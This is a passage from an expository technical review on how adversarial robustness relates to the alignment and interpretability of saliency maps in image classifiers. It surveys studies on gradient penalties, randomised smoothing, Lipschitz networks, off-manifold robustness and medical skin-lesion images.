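Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved the same split. The one-ReLU network from the discussion of Integrated Gradients, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 1, and the gradient term of 0.5 is the whole output because the bias contributions, 1 and −1, cancel. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and the whole output of 1 comes from the outer bias.

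The bias term is rarely small in practice. It includes the running averages of batch normalisation, a common layer that recentres and rescales the values passing through it, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these averages are often much larger than the ordinary biases. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports that setting the biases of trained ImageNet networks to zero ruins the accuracy of most. But Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth found in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that networks built without biases from the start lose surprisingly little accuracy, so the bias-free case is at least practical.

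With more than two classes, the distance to the boundary depends on the rival classes. Etmann and colleagues approximate it by the linearised robustness:

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{S_c(x) - S_j(x)}{\|\nabla S_c(x) - \nabla S_j(x)\|_2}$$

The distance from an image to the boundary with a rival class can be estimated by dividing the predicted class's lead over the rival by the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce that lead. This rate is the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. Suppose the lead over a cat is 2 and the gradients differ by a vector of length 4, while the lead over a fox is 3 and the length is 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the fox is the nearest rival, even though its logit is lower than the cat's. The formula is exact only if the network is linear all the way to the boundary. Networks usually aren't, but on both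 MNIST and ImageNet the estimates correlated closely with the distances that a strong attack found.

Let $k$ be the nearest rival, $h$ the gradient of the lead $S_c - S_k$, and $β$ the part of the lead that comes from biases. The lead is then $x \cdot h + β$, and the linearised robustness is $|x \cdot h + β| / \|h\|$. In a network without biases, this equals the alignment of the image with $h$, which Etmann and colleagues call the binarised alignment.

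A saliency map normally shows $g$, the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone, and real networks have biases. Theorem 2 allows for both differences:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \frac{|x \cdot h|}{\|h\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|h\|} \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\| \left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\| + \frac{|\beta|}{\|h\|}$$

The term with β is the error due to biases, and the term with ‖x‖ is the error due to $g$ and $h$ pointing in different directions.

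This inequality gives only an upper bound on robustness, so it does not prove that robust networks must have aligned maps. Rearranging it shows that alignment is at least the robustness minus the two errors, which is informative only if the errors are small. In the linear example with weights (4, −3), raising the bias from 10 to 20 doubles the robustness from 2 to 4, but alignment remains zero and the bias error makes up the whole difference. The direction error can weaken the bound just as much. If $g$ and $h$ are 60° apart, it equals ‖x‖, the largest value alignment can take. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that the right-hand side may be far larger than the left, and they use the inequality mainly to identify where robustness and alignment diverge.

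Their Theorem 3 removes the bias error by shifting the image along $h$. For the weights (4, −3) with a bias of 10, the shifted image is (4.6, 2.8), and its alignment is 2, which equals the robustness at the original image. But people compare a saliency map with the original image, so this alignment is less relevant to the resemblance they notice.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

Whether alignment rises with robustness is therefore an empirical question, which Etmann and colleagues tested using double backpropagation rather than adversarial training. Double backpropagation adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the squared length of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, when the attacks are small, training on a mixture of ordinary and ℓ2-attacked images amounts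 to penalising the length of this gradient. Etmann and colleagues' results therefore apply fairly directly to ℓ2 adversarial training, but much less directly to ℓ∞ training with large budgets.

For each network, Etmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 validation images with three methods: a search along the loss gradient, an ℓ2 form of PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the closest adversarial example. They compared medians because the gradient search in particular produced outliers.

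| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 16 small convolutional networks | 7 fine-tuned ResNet-50s |
| Penalty strength λ | 10 to 180,000 | 10⁴ to 10⁷ |
| Median alignment as median robustness grows | Rises, then levels off | Rises throughout, at an increasing rate |
| Alignment and robustness, image by image | Strongly correlated | No visible correlation |
| Median size of x·h relative to that of the lead | Near 100%, then below 50% once median robustness passes about 2.4 | From about 40% to almost 100% |

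The paper's text reports the rise from 40% to almost 100% as an MNIST result, but the plots in the conference slides of Etmann and colleagues show that it is an ImageNet result.

All three attacks gave the same pattern. On ImageNet, more robust networks had better aligned maps, but within a network the more robust images did not. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network has robustness 1, 2 and 3 on three images, with alignments 2, 5 and 2, so the correlation between them is zero. If all six numbers are twice as large for a second network, both medians double but the correlation is still zero. Robustness can therefore predict which network has the better aligned maps without predicting which of a network's maps are better aligned. So an unusually image-like map from a robust ImageNet model is no reason to think that this particular prediction is unusually hard to overturn.

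Etmann and colleagues add a statistical explanation. On ImageNet, the inner product of the image with the normalised gradient had a median of about zero, so it was negative about as often as positive. Alignment is the absolute value of this inner product, so its median measures the spread of the inner products around zero, and this spread grew with robustness. If zero stands for mid-grey, a negative inner product means that slightly increasing the image's contrast would lower the logit of the predicted class. In that case, the map is closer to a photographic negative of the image than to a copy.

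### Local linearity

To explain the difference between the datasets, Etmann and colleagues compared how much the gradient term x·h and the biases contribute to the lead over the nearest rival. If the gradient term dominates, the network behaves locally like the linear classifier without a bias, so robustness and alignment should nearly coincide.

On ImageNet, the gradient term became more dominant as the penalty grew. The binarised alignment rose from under 0.55 to almost 0.85 of the tighter bound in Theorem 2, and ordinary alignment as a share of the looser bound rose about sevenfold. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes these very nonlinear networks more linear, so that alignment grows both because robustness grows and because the two become more closely linked. That would explain why alignment grows at an increasing rate.

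On MNIST the networks were almost linear in this sense at first, which fits the strong image-by-image correlation. Strong penalties then made the bias term larger. Alignment rose with robustness, but the link between the two also weakened, and the two effects roughly cancelled. The gradient term's share drops at about the same median robustness at which alignment levels off. This is decent evidence for the explanation, though it comes from one architecture and one training method.

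The explanation works less well for individual photographs. The lead of the predicted class is positive by definition, so wherever x·h is negative, the bias term must be positive and larger in magnitude. Etmann and colleagues report that their findings about individual images also hold for the binarised alignment, which suggests that x·h is negative for about half the images. Biases then can't be negligible for those images, even if the median size of x·h is close to the median lead, because two medians can be close when the values for individual images differ, as they apparently do here.

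The alignments on ImageNet are also small in absolute terms. In the slides, the median for the most robust network is only a few hundred. The robustness values are of the same size, which implies that pixel values run from roughly 0 to 255. On that scale, a typical 224 × 224 colour photograph has a vector length in the tens of thousands, so the angle between image and map would be about 89°, even for the best network. People can recognise a dog in such a map, probably because its edges recur there, but this barely raises the pixel-by-pixel inner product. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also reports low values using a quite different measure, the overlap between the main directions in which natural images vary and a set of directions derived from the network. This overlap rises with robustness, but only to slightly above chance.

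### Other explanations, and the converse

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) also starts from the decision boundary but compares the map with the boundary's direction instead of with the image. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. If the piece containing the image doesn't reach the nearest stretch of boundary, the gradient at the image may be perpendicular to some other surface that plays no part in the decision. By their Proposition 1, if the map changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance and the boundary is a distance $d$ away, the map differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda d$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty strength.) The maps of robust networks tend to change slowly, so they should describe the nearby boundary better.

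On ImageNet, the difference between the ordinary map and the map at the boundary was 8.48 for the standard model and 0.41 after ℓ2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 59.9 and 1.23. These figures overstate how much closer the maps became, because adversarial training would have reduced the difference just by shrinking the gradients. The maps can't have been scaled to length 1, since two vectors of that length differ by at most 2. Dividing by the gradient's length, as the alignment measure does, would have avoided this.

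If Wang and colleagues are right, the maps of robust models describe the decision boundary more faithfully, but this does not explain why the boundary's direction should look like the object in the image, such as a dog. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) argues that adversarial training moves loss gradients closer to the image manifold, the small region of pixel space that natural images occupy.

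If robustness and image-like gradients are really connected, training for the gradients might also produce the robustness. Etmann and colleagues suggested penalising

$$\|x\|^2 \|\nabla S_c(x)\|^2 - \big(x \cdot \nabla S_c(x)\big)^2$$

which is zero when image and gradient point in the same or opposite directions. They warned that the penalty also shrinks the gradient, which makes a network more robust regardless of alignment, so any benefit would be hard to attribute.

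Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, found a way to separate the two effects. They took SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network and trained new networks, without any attacks, to have small gradients that matched these maps. As a control, they shuffled the pixels of the maps, which destroys the picture but keeps the same values. On CIFAR-10, under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, accuracy was as follows:

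| Training | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 32.27% |
| Matching shuffled maps | 85.70% | 29.19% |
| Matching intact maps | 85.69% | 46.64% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 80/255 | 90.34% | 59.43% |

Small gradients explain much of the gain in robustness, but intact maps add about 17 percentage points over shuffled ones at the same ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels. Robustness fell as they shuffled more pixels, even though the gradients became smaller, so gradient size can't explain the drop.

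The structure of the map therefore matters for robustness. However, the target maps came from a robust network, so training on them may have transferred some of what that network had learned. Noack and colleagues also matched gradients to maps, not to the images themselves. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, likewise report that training directly for perceptually aligned gradients, in which a person can recognise the object's structure, makes networks more robust. More robustness doesn't always mean better gradients, though, since *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) finds aligned gradients at intermediate levels of robustness but not in weakly or excessively robust networks.

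### From alignment to interpretability

Etmann and colleagues measured alignment because they thought people respond to it when they call a map interpretable. They caution against equating alignment with interpretability, and several reasons for that caution follow from the formula.

Alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) shifted MNIST images from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. Every prediction and input gradient stayed the same, but the product of gradient and image, which is used to compute alignment, changed. In the two-pixel example, subtracting 4 from each pixel turns the image (3, 4) into (−1, 0). Compensating biases keep the three classifiers' robustness at 5, 3 and 0, but their alignments, which had the same values, become 0.6,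 1 and 0.8. The classifier whose map was a perfect copy of the image now has the lowest alignment, although its map and behaviour are unchanged.

Pixels with the value zero contribute nothing to the product, as in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and affect alignment only through the gradient's length. For an image (3, 4, 0), the map (3, 4, 0) has an alignment of 5 and the map (3, 4, 5) has one of about 3.5, whether the extra 5 is noise or important. In MNIST the whole background is zero, but it can still matter. Noack and colleagues show a map for a handwritten 3 that highlights the empty places where added strokes would turn it into a 6. Highlighting these places is a sensible way to explain the prediction, but it lowers the alignment. In photographs, the zero-valued pixels may be grey instead of black. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) points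 out that ImageNet classifiers often use a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, on which zero is mid-grey, so multiplying by the image suppresses the scores of naturally grey objects.

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles both robustness and alignment but leaves the saliency map unchanged. Some of the correlation between the two across MNIST images could therefore come from thicker strokes, which raise the pixel total, rather than from maps that look more like their digits. Dividing alignment by the image's Euclidean norm would remove this effect.

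The most serious problem for interpretability is that a map can raise its alignment by copying the image. Suppose that in the image (3, 4) the first pixel belongs to the object and the second to the background. A map that marks only the object, (1, 0), has an alignment of 3, while one that also reproduces the background, (3, 4), has an alignment of 5. A network that relies on the background can therefore have a better aligned map than one that relies on the object, and alignment alone doesn't show which one a network relies on.

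Etmann and colleagues expect that, for most kinds of images, saliency maps will become more interpretable as alignment increases within the regions that distinguish the classes. This is plausible, but they computed alignment over whole images and did not ask anyone to judge the maps.

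## Other training methods that give clearer gradients

Etmann and colleagues obtained image-like maps without using attacks during training, so adversarial training isn't the only way to get them. Several other methods also make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in the image. Comparing these methods helps separate the effects of robustness from those specific to adversarial training.

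### Penalising the gradient

The most direct method adds the size of the input gradient to the loss. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used double backpropagation, which adds λ times the gradient's squared length. Etmann and colleagues later used the same penalty. Each weight update then requires second derivatives, which slightly more than doubled Ross and Doshi-Velez's training time per batch. Their form of adversarial training roughly tripled it.

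Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and letters in many typefaces. Judged by eye, the gradients of the penalised networks were smoother and made more intuitive sense than those of standard networks, while adversarial training brought only a slight improvement. The paper makes no quantitative claim about this. The comparison also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because it used the single-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3, and Mądry and colleagues found that training with large single steps gives no resistance to PGD.

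Ross and Doshi-Velez then ran a pilot study with 11 people. They altered images of digits until a network predicted a chosen wrong digit, and asked the participants which labels seemed plausible. On MNIST, participants considered the wrong digit the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network and 2.0% of those made with a standard one. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Participants also found the penalised networks' mistakes unreasonable less often, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. Because the attacks follow the gradients, these results suggest that the penalised networks' gradients pointed towards changes that people could recognise. But the participants did not see saliency maps, and the study did not include adversarially trained networks.

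### Choosing the shape of the penalty

For small budgets, adversarial training also penalises the gradient, and the limit on the attack determines which norm it penalises. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this to design the map. They replace the fixed budget with a cost $h(\delta)$, which they subtract from what the attack gains:

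$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_\delta \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - h(\delta) \Big]$$

If the loss is nearly linear around the image, the inner maximum is about

$$L(\theta, x, y) + h^*\big(\nabla_x L\big), \qquad h^*(g) = \max_\delta \big( g \cdot \delta - h(\delta) \big)$$

$h^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. If $h$ is zero inside an ℓ∞ budget and infinite outside it, $h^*$ is the ℓ1 penalty. One can also choose a penalty on the map first and then derive the attack that produces it.

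Gong and colleagues did this for two penalties besides the ℓ1 norm. The group norm divides the image into patches and adds up the Euclidean lengths of the gradient within them. With patches of two pixels, the gradients (3, 4 | 0, 0) and (3, 0 | 0, 4) both have an ℓ1 norm of 7, but their group norms are 5 and 7. The penalty therefore favours maps whose bright pixels lie together in a few patches. The elastic net adds a squared ℓ2 term to the ℓ1 norm:

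$$h^*(g) = \varepsilon_1 \|g\|_1 + \varepsilon_2 \|g\|_2^2$$

The matching attack can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon_1$ without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows quadratically. With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.05$, the best attack on a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 changes it by 0.03. This gains 0.006, and the attack's penalty is 0.002. The difference of 0.004 equals the elastic-net penalty for this pixel.

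Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette and measured the faithfulness of the saliency maps with DiffROAR. This score compares how much predictive information remains in the images after removing the pixels a map ranks highest with how much remains after removing those it ranks lowest. A higher score means the map ranks the more predictive pixels higher. They averaged the score over nine removal levels and three initialisations.

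| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| ℓ1 norm, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| ℓ1 norm, ε = 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| ℓ1 norm, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |
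| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.05 | 61.84% | 2.11% | 84.69% |

Mild penalties improved both sparsity and DiffROAR with little or no loss of accuracy. Stronger penalties made the maps even sparser but lost most of the gain in DiffROAR, and the strongest group-norm penalty did clearly worse than standard training. Sparsity is therefore a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness. The gains in DiffROAR were also small, at most about 1.4 percentage points over standard training.

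Gong and colleagues also report fidelity, a measure of faithfulness relative to the plain gradient. In one example, deleting the weak scores from a finished map raised its Gini index from 41.64% to 71.53% but reduced its fidelity to 17.16%, whereas elastic-net training reached a Gini index of 69.99% with a fidelity of 100%. Elastic-net training scores 100% by definition because it changes the network and still uses the plain gradient as the map, so the score doesn't test whether the map describes the new network well.

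The maps were also tested on artificial images in which the pixels that distinguish the classes are known. The maps of a standard ResNet-34 marked 44.47% of these pixels, and 16.22% of the pixels they marked were correct. With elastic-net training the figures rose to 65.65% and 31.29%. When the maps were also scored on identifying, as a separate category, pixels that only show where the object is, elastic-net training lowered recall from 9.86% to 8.35% and precision from 32.58% to 26.83%, because the sparser maps drop these less important pixels. Both tests compare the map with the data, but a faithful map should mark the location pixels if the network uses them.

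The same framework can make saliency maps more like maps of human attention. Gong and colleagues used bird photographs with records of where experts had looked, and penalised the gradient at each pixel in proportion to how little attention it had received. On the pixels that had received the most attention, they reversed the attack so that it lowered the loss. As they strengthened the penalty, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency and attention maps rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%.

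Finally, as a control, Gong and colleagues added the norms directly to the ordinary loss, without an attack. This objective is, to a first approximation, the same as the one with the attack, but it did not produce structured maps. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez, and Etmann and colleagues, did not have this problem, perhaps because they penalised the squared length of the gradient, which is smooth everywhere, whereas all three of Gong and colleagues' penalties have kinks at zero. If so, an attack may sometimes be the more practical way to impose a gradient penalty, even where the penalty itself makes the map clearer.

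### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing makes a network robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \big[ f(x + \xi) \big]$$

This gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest averaged probabilities and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

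$$\frac{\sigma}{2} \Big( \Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2) \Big)$$

can change the predicted class. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this radius is about 0.64. In practice a computer can only estimate the average from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

The derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives, so the plain gradient of a smoothed network is a SmoothGrad map of the underlying network. Ross and Doshi-Velez objected that smoothing a map after training can hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, which an attack could exploit. This objection no longer applies if the smoothed network also makes the predictions, because the smooth map is then the actual gradient of the classifier in use.

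Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested smoothing on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. Like Tsipras and colleagues, they changed photographs by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40. They used 300 small steps that raised the logit of a chosen class. The photographs only became grainier with a standard network, but with the smoothed network they took on recognisable features of the chosen class, much as they did with an adversarially trained one. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network did not greatly change the quality of the images.

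The amount of noise mattered more. With σ = 1, the procedure tended to produce a single object of the chosen class, whereas with σ = 0.25 it scattered features across the picture. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence. One picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

These results show that clear gradients can arise without adversarial training, but they are less direct evidence about saliency maps. A picture made in 300 steps accumulates 300 gradients, so weak structure in each could add up to a clear image even if a single map would still look noisy. Kaur and colleagues also judged the pictures by eye. The underlying network had been trained on noisy photographs, which may explain some of the effect that seems to come from the averaging.

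### Limiting the slope

A function is 1-Lipschitz if the difference between its values at two points is never larger than the distance between the points. A network has this property if every layer has it, which designers can ensure by restricting the weights. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combine this restriction with a loss from the theory of optimal transport. For two classes, +1 and −1, they minimise

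$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y = -1}\big[f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y = +1}\big[f(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big]$$

The first two terms push the scores of the two classes apart, and the Lipschitz restriction keeps the gap between them from growing without limit. The largest possible gap equals the average distance between paired images from the two classes, when the pairs are chosen to make that average as small as possible. The last term penalises images whose margin is below $m$, because the first two terms alone produce a poor classifier.

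Serrurier and colleagues prove that if a function minimises this loss exactly, its gradient at an image points along the line to the image's partner in the other class. If the classes are also well separated, the nearest adversarial example lies on this line, at a distance equal to the size of the score. Suppose each class has only one image, (3, 4) for class +1 and (0, 0) for class −1. The images are 5 apart, and one optimal function scores them 2.5 and −2.5. Its gradient at (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.5 times this gradient from (3, 4) gives (1.5, 2), which is on the decision boundary, and subtracting 5 times the gradient gives (0, 0), the other image.

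In this ideal case, the saliency map is a rescaled difference between two images, which is why it contains recognisable shapes. An attack also shows what would have to change in the image for the prediction to be different. On MNIST, following the gradient of such a network turned a 0 into a legible 5.

Serrurier and colleagues report that the plain gradients of these networks scored better on several explanation metrics than most of the elaborate methods, and about as well as SmoothGrad. On ImageNet the maps also agreed unusually well with the regions that people had marked as important. However, these networks differ from the unconstrained ones in both the slope limit and the loss, so the comparison alone can't show which matters. The proofs apply only to the exact minimum, which a trained network approximates at best. The pairing also minimises the average distance in pixels, so a photograph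 and its partner may have little in common in meaning.

### The image manifold

None of this explains why penalizing only the size of the gradient should make the gradient for a dog image look like a dog. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, by Kim, Seo and Jeon, proposes that adversarial training moves gradients closer to the image manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, makes this idea more precise and extends it to other forms of robust training.

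Small changes to a photograph come in two kinds. Some lead to another plausible photograph, for example by making a bird's beak slightly longer. These changes run along the manifold. Changes perpendicular to it, such as adding static, lead to something that no camera would record. For random noise $u$ with a perpendicular part $u_{\text{off}}$, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju compare how much the two change the output:

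$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

A network is off-manifold robust if ρ is small, meaning that the perpendicular part of the noise contributes little to the change in output. Their Theorem 1 states that, for very small Gaussian noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the manifold. For example, suppose that images have two pixels, the manifold runs along the first pixel's axis, and the gradient is (3, 1). Noise of variance σ² in each pixel produces a change in output with variance 10σ², of which the second pixel contributes σ². So ρ is 0.1, which is also the perpendicular share of the gradient's squared length.

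An off-manifold robust network must therefore have a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold, where it describes a change from one plausible image to another. What remains to explain is why robust training makes a network robust in this particular way, since an attack or a gradient penalty treats all directions alike. The argument is that the squared gradient penalty splits into two parts:

$$\lambda \|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

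The training images all lie on the manifold, and the network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart. The penalty removes the perpendicular part of the gradient first, because reducing the part along the manifold lowers accuracy and reducing the perpendicular part does not.

A linear classifier shows where the noise in a standard map could come from. If a pixel is black (value zero) in every training image, its weight never affects the training loss. Ordinary gradient descent leaves this weight at its random starting value, and the saliency map displays that value. Weight decay, the linear version of the gradient penalty, shrinks the weight towards zero.

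Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju tested the account on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing or ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To measure how image-like the gradients were, they compared them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator from which one can compute the direction that makes an image more probable. A standard measure of perceived similarity, LPIPS, supplied the comparison. As they strengthened the robust training, all three methods went through the same stages:

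| Robust training | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than along it | High | High | Noisy |
| Intermediate | Low | Almost unchanged | Still high | Most image-like |
| Excessive | Very low | Falling | Falling steeply | Less image-like again |

Too much training does harm because a classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold. If a cat gradually turns into a dog, for example, the prediction should change. Networks trained on small ImageNet photographs showed the same decline. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already noticed that too strong a gradient penalty tends to give all the classes' log-probabilities the same gradient, which can't show what distinguishes one class from another.

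Three quite different training methods give similar results, which is good evidence that off-manifold robustness matters more than using attacks. But Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju acknowledge that they haven't proved that robust training must produce off-manifold robustness.

They also make a stronger claim, that clear gradients lie on what they call the signal manifold. This contains only the parts of an image that carry information about its class, such as the bird without its background. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true class probabilities, lie there. Their comparison with the diffusion model supports this claim less well than the weaker one. By Bayes' rule, the ideal gradient is

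$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The last term cancels structure unrelated to the class. They used only the first term on the right as their reference, so a gradient that copied the background could also score well.

In a separate test of the background's effect, an uninformative letter A was added to MNIST digits, and noise was put on either the digit or the letter. Even a standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably. This supports the claim on a very simple task. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background often carries information about the label, so even the ideal classifier's gradient may highlight the whole picture.

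### From clear maps to robustness

The connection also seems to run the other way, since both Ganz and colleagues and Noack and colleagues made networks more robust by training them for clear gradients. Noack and colleagues used the loss

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x S_y(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|\nabla_x S_y(x)\|_2$$

where $I(x)$ is a target map from another network. The cosine term matches the direction of the gradient to the target, and the last term keeps the gradient small.

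Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the target maps. On CIFAR-10, under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, matching the SmoothGrad maps of a standard network gave an accuracy of 28.00%, slightly less than matching shuffled maps, and matching its plain gradients gave 16.69%. With an adversarially trained network, matching the plain gradients gave 39.93% and matching the SmoothGrad maps gave 46.64%. Because both sets of maps came from the same adversarially trained network, Noack and colleagues take the higher accuracy with SmoothGrad maps as a sign that their method does more than copy that network's robustness. But a SmoothGrad map also reflects how the network behaves around the image, so it may transfer more of what the network has learned.

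The robustness was also limited. Against an ℓ2 attack of 320/255, a network trained to match the SmoothGrad maps of a strongly adversarially trained one reached 12.42% accuracy, compared with 58.29% for the network that supplied the maps. Noack and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it needs a network that is already robust.

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used ready-made saliency maps in place of attacks, without training the gradients. A class score falls if every pixel moves against the sign of its derivative, so a map of the correct class provides a perturbation that takes little computation. They changed most pixels at random early in training, then relied increasingly on the map. After 50 epochs, only about 8% of the changes were random. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a five-step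 PGD attack, with maps made by guided backpropagation, a method that keeps only positive influences on the class score.

| Training | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.71% | 0.28% |
| Uniform random noise | 61.23% | 2.56% |
| Maps from a standard ResNet-10 | 10.87% | 0.00% |
| Maps from a robust ResNet-10 | 63.33% | 3.69% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 77.89% | 61.18% |

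Mangla and colleagues conclude that better saliency maps make networks more robust, but most of the gain comes from adding noise. Even the maps of a robust network improve on noise by only one or two percentage points. Object outlines and bounding boxes, which served as crude maps for other datasets, also did little better than noise. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy under the weakest attack was 63.20% after standard training, 64.56% with noise and 66.17% with outlines.

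The standard network's guided backpropagation maps did great harm, although the method is known for clean-looking pictures. One possible reason is that the perturbation depends on the correct label, so a network could learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object. The method used to make the maps also affected the outcome. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SmoothGrad maps of a standard network gave 39.22% accuracy under the weakest attack, nearly as much as maps of a robust network (40.01%) and well above noise (33.15%). Guided backpropagation maps of the same standard network gave 20.53%, less than standard training (25.83%), so clean-looking maps do not necessarily help to make a network robust.

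## Evidence from medical images

Results from photographs of dogs and birds may not hold for medical images. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues suspected that diagnosis depends more on small changes in texture across a region than ordinary recognition does. Adversarial training seems to make networks rely less on texture, as Zhang and Zhu found with everyday objects, so it might make them less sensitive to the changes that matter for diagnosis. Medical datasets also tend to be small, and a robust network usually needs more training images than a standard one.

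Medical classifiers may be easier to attack, too. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments by Ma, Niu and colleagues in which the loss changed more abruptly around a medical image than around a photograph, and attacks on medical classifiers were more effective. They suspected that the networks were too complex for the task and that intricate textures also played a part.

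Medical images allow a better test of saliency maps, because a radiologist or surgeon can often mark the part of a scan that justifies the diagnosis. Researchers can then compare the map with an expert's judgement instead of their own.

### Skin lesions

Margeloiu and colleagues believed their study was the first to use adversarial training to make medical classifiers more interpretable. They used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images of seven types of skin lesion. The most common type has 58 times as many images as the rarest, so they drew a balanced subset of melanomas, ordinary moles and benign keratoses (harmless growths). This gave them 2,400 images for training and 897 for testing.

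The researchers started with a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They chose settings such as the learning rate for ordinary training, then reused them for adversarial training, in which they attacked every image with seven-step PGD under various ℓ2 budgets. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks did not make the saliency maps sparser on CIFAR-10, so any improvement here should be in the location of the bright pixels.

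They recommend a budget of about 4 for 224 × 224 colour images. Such an image has 150,528 values, and an attack that spreads the budget evenly changes each by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget has to double to allow the same change per pixel in an image twice as wide and twice as high.

The standard model's gradient maps were noisy and bore little relation to the lesion. As the perturbation budget in adversarial training grew from 0.5 to 4, the bright pixels moved onto the lesion. The maps were usually clearest at budgets between 3 and 5, and they were very noisy at 8 and above. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju later found a similar rise and decline in map quality on CIFAR-10.

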